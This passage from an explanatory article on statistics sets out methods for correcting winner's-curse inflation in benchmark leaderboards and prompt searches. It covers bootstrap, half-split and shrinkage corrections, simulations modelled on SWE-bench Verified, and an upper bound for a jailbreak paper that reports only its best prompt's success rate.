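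A small m subtracts too much when one candidate is truly ahead, because the extra noise hides its lead. In the simulation of two models with true rates of 50% and 60%, the inflation was only 0.008 points, but the default, which drew 268 of the 500 tasks, subtracted 0.18 points, and drawing 41 tasks subtracted 0.82. No single m is best for every leaderboard, and Xu and colleagues know of no general way to choose it that comes with a guarantee.

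On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. These two entries finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry did in 26.4%, so the order at the top is largely undecided. Across all 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceeded one point. The default value of m may be cautious when the top scores are close, since it gave the smallest correction on every benchmark among the six values Xu and colleagues tried.

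The method also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one source. SWE-bench tasks come from a few software projects, but allowing for this barely changed the correction for SWE-bench Verified. For a set of telecom customer-service tasks, grouping the tasks by their three problem types raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though three groups are too few to make the second figure reliable.

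Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They picked the leader on one half, corrected its score using that half alone and compared the result with its score on the other half. The correction cut the size of the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73, but results varied between benchmarks. On a 50-task instruction-following test, the leader's score was 7.8 points too high before correction and 3.2 points too high after it. On a 50-task airline test, the corrected score was 1.6 points too low.

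They also simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each entry's true score, and compared several corrections. The table shows the results for the top entry in percentage points, where "typical error" is again the root-mean-square error.

| Correction | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
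| Bootstrap with fewer items | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage probably did badly because it used all 173 entries. The many weak ones make the true spread look wide, so the method leaves most of the leader's advantage in place, even though the leader is barely ahead of its closest rivals. This version also ignored correlations between entries. A version that used only the leading entries might do better, but choosing which entries to include would be another decision based on the same scores.

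The half-split correction starts with the average drop in the winner's score from one random half of the items to the other, which Chang and colleagues also measured for checkpoints. The researcher multiplies this drop by 0.71, because inflation is smaller by a factor of √2 on the full set, and subtracts the result from the winner's full-set score. For ten equally good prompts, the average correction is 7 points, which matches the true inflation. If the prompts' true spread equals the noise, the correction is 5.8 points, while the true inflation is 5. The half-split correction had the smallest average error in the simulation, but it varied more between leaderboards than the bootstrap correction did.

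Even the best method left a typical error of 1.55 points, because removing the bias doesn't remove the chance error in a score based on a few hundred items.

### What a reader needs in order to apply a correction

All four kinds of correction work best with the result of every candidate on every item. The ten-prompt calculations for simultaneous intervals, shrinkage and conditional inference used only total scores because the errors were independent. When candidates share items, the item-by-item results are needed to estimate how much of their error is shared, and the bootstrap requires them in any case. A jailbreak paper could supply these results in a small file with one row per request and one column per prompt.

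Suppose a paper reports only that its best prompt succeeded on 37% of 100 requests. A reader can't tell whether the second-best prompt scored 36% or 20%, so the average inflation for such a search could be close to zero or several points. If the paper also says that the researcher tried ten prompts, the reader can calculate an upper limit. If the errors are normal and not negatively correlated, the average inflation is at most the standard error times κ, the expected-maximum multiplier, which is about 1.54 for ten prompts. The standard error for a score of 37% is 4.8 points, so the limit is about 7.4 points. The inflation in any single search can exceed this limit.

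If the paper doesn't give the number of candidates, the reader has to guess, but the limit rises slowly as that number grows. Assuming 1,000 prompts instead of ten raises it only to about 16 points. The limit applies only if the researcher wrote all the prompts before seeing any results and would have reported the winner whatever it scored.

None of the four corrections handles a search that rewrites its candidates in response to their scores. They also don't remove a judge's systematic errors, because those errors are the same in every resample. Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, can handle an adaptive search, but only because it uses items that the search did not use.

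### Matching methods to situations

| Situation | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of candidates, chosen by any rule | Simultaneous interval | Wide, and leaves the estimate uncorrected |
| Dozens of similar candidates | Shrinkage towards the average | Misleading if a few very weak candidates widen the spread |
| Thousands of candidates, such as SAE features | Tweedie's formula | Least certain for the top candidate |
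| Winner chosen by highest score, interval needed | Hybrid interval | Needs roughly normal errors; estimate is unstable in close races |
| Guarantee needed for one particular winner | Conditional interval | Can be uselessly wide in close races |
| Leaderboard with item-by-item results | Bootstrap with fewer items, or repeated half-splits | Can overcorrect a clear leader |
| Only the winner's score and the number of candidates known | Upper limit from κ | Can't show whether there was any inflation |
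| Many rounds on the same items | None of these; score the winner on fresh items | Needs new data |
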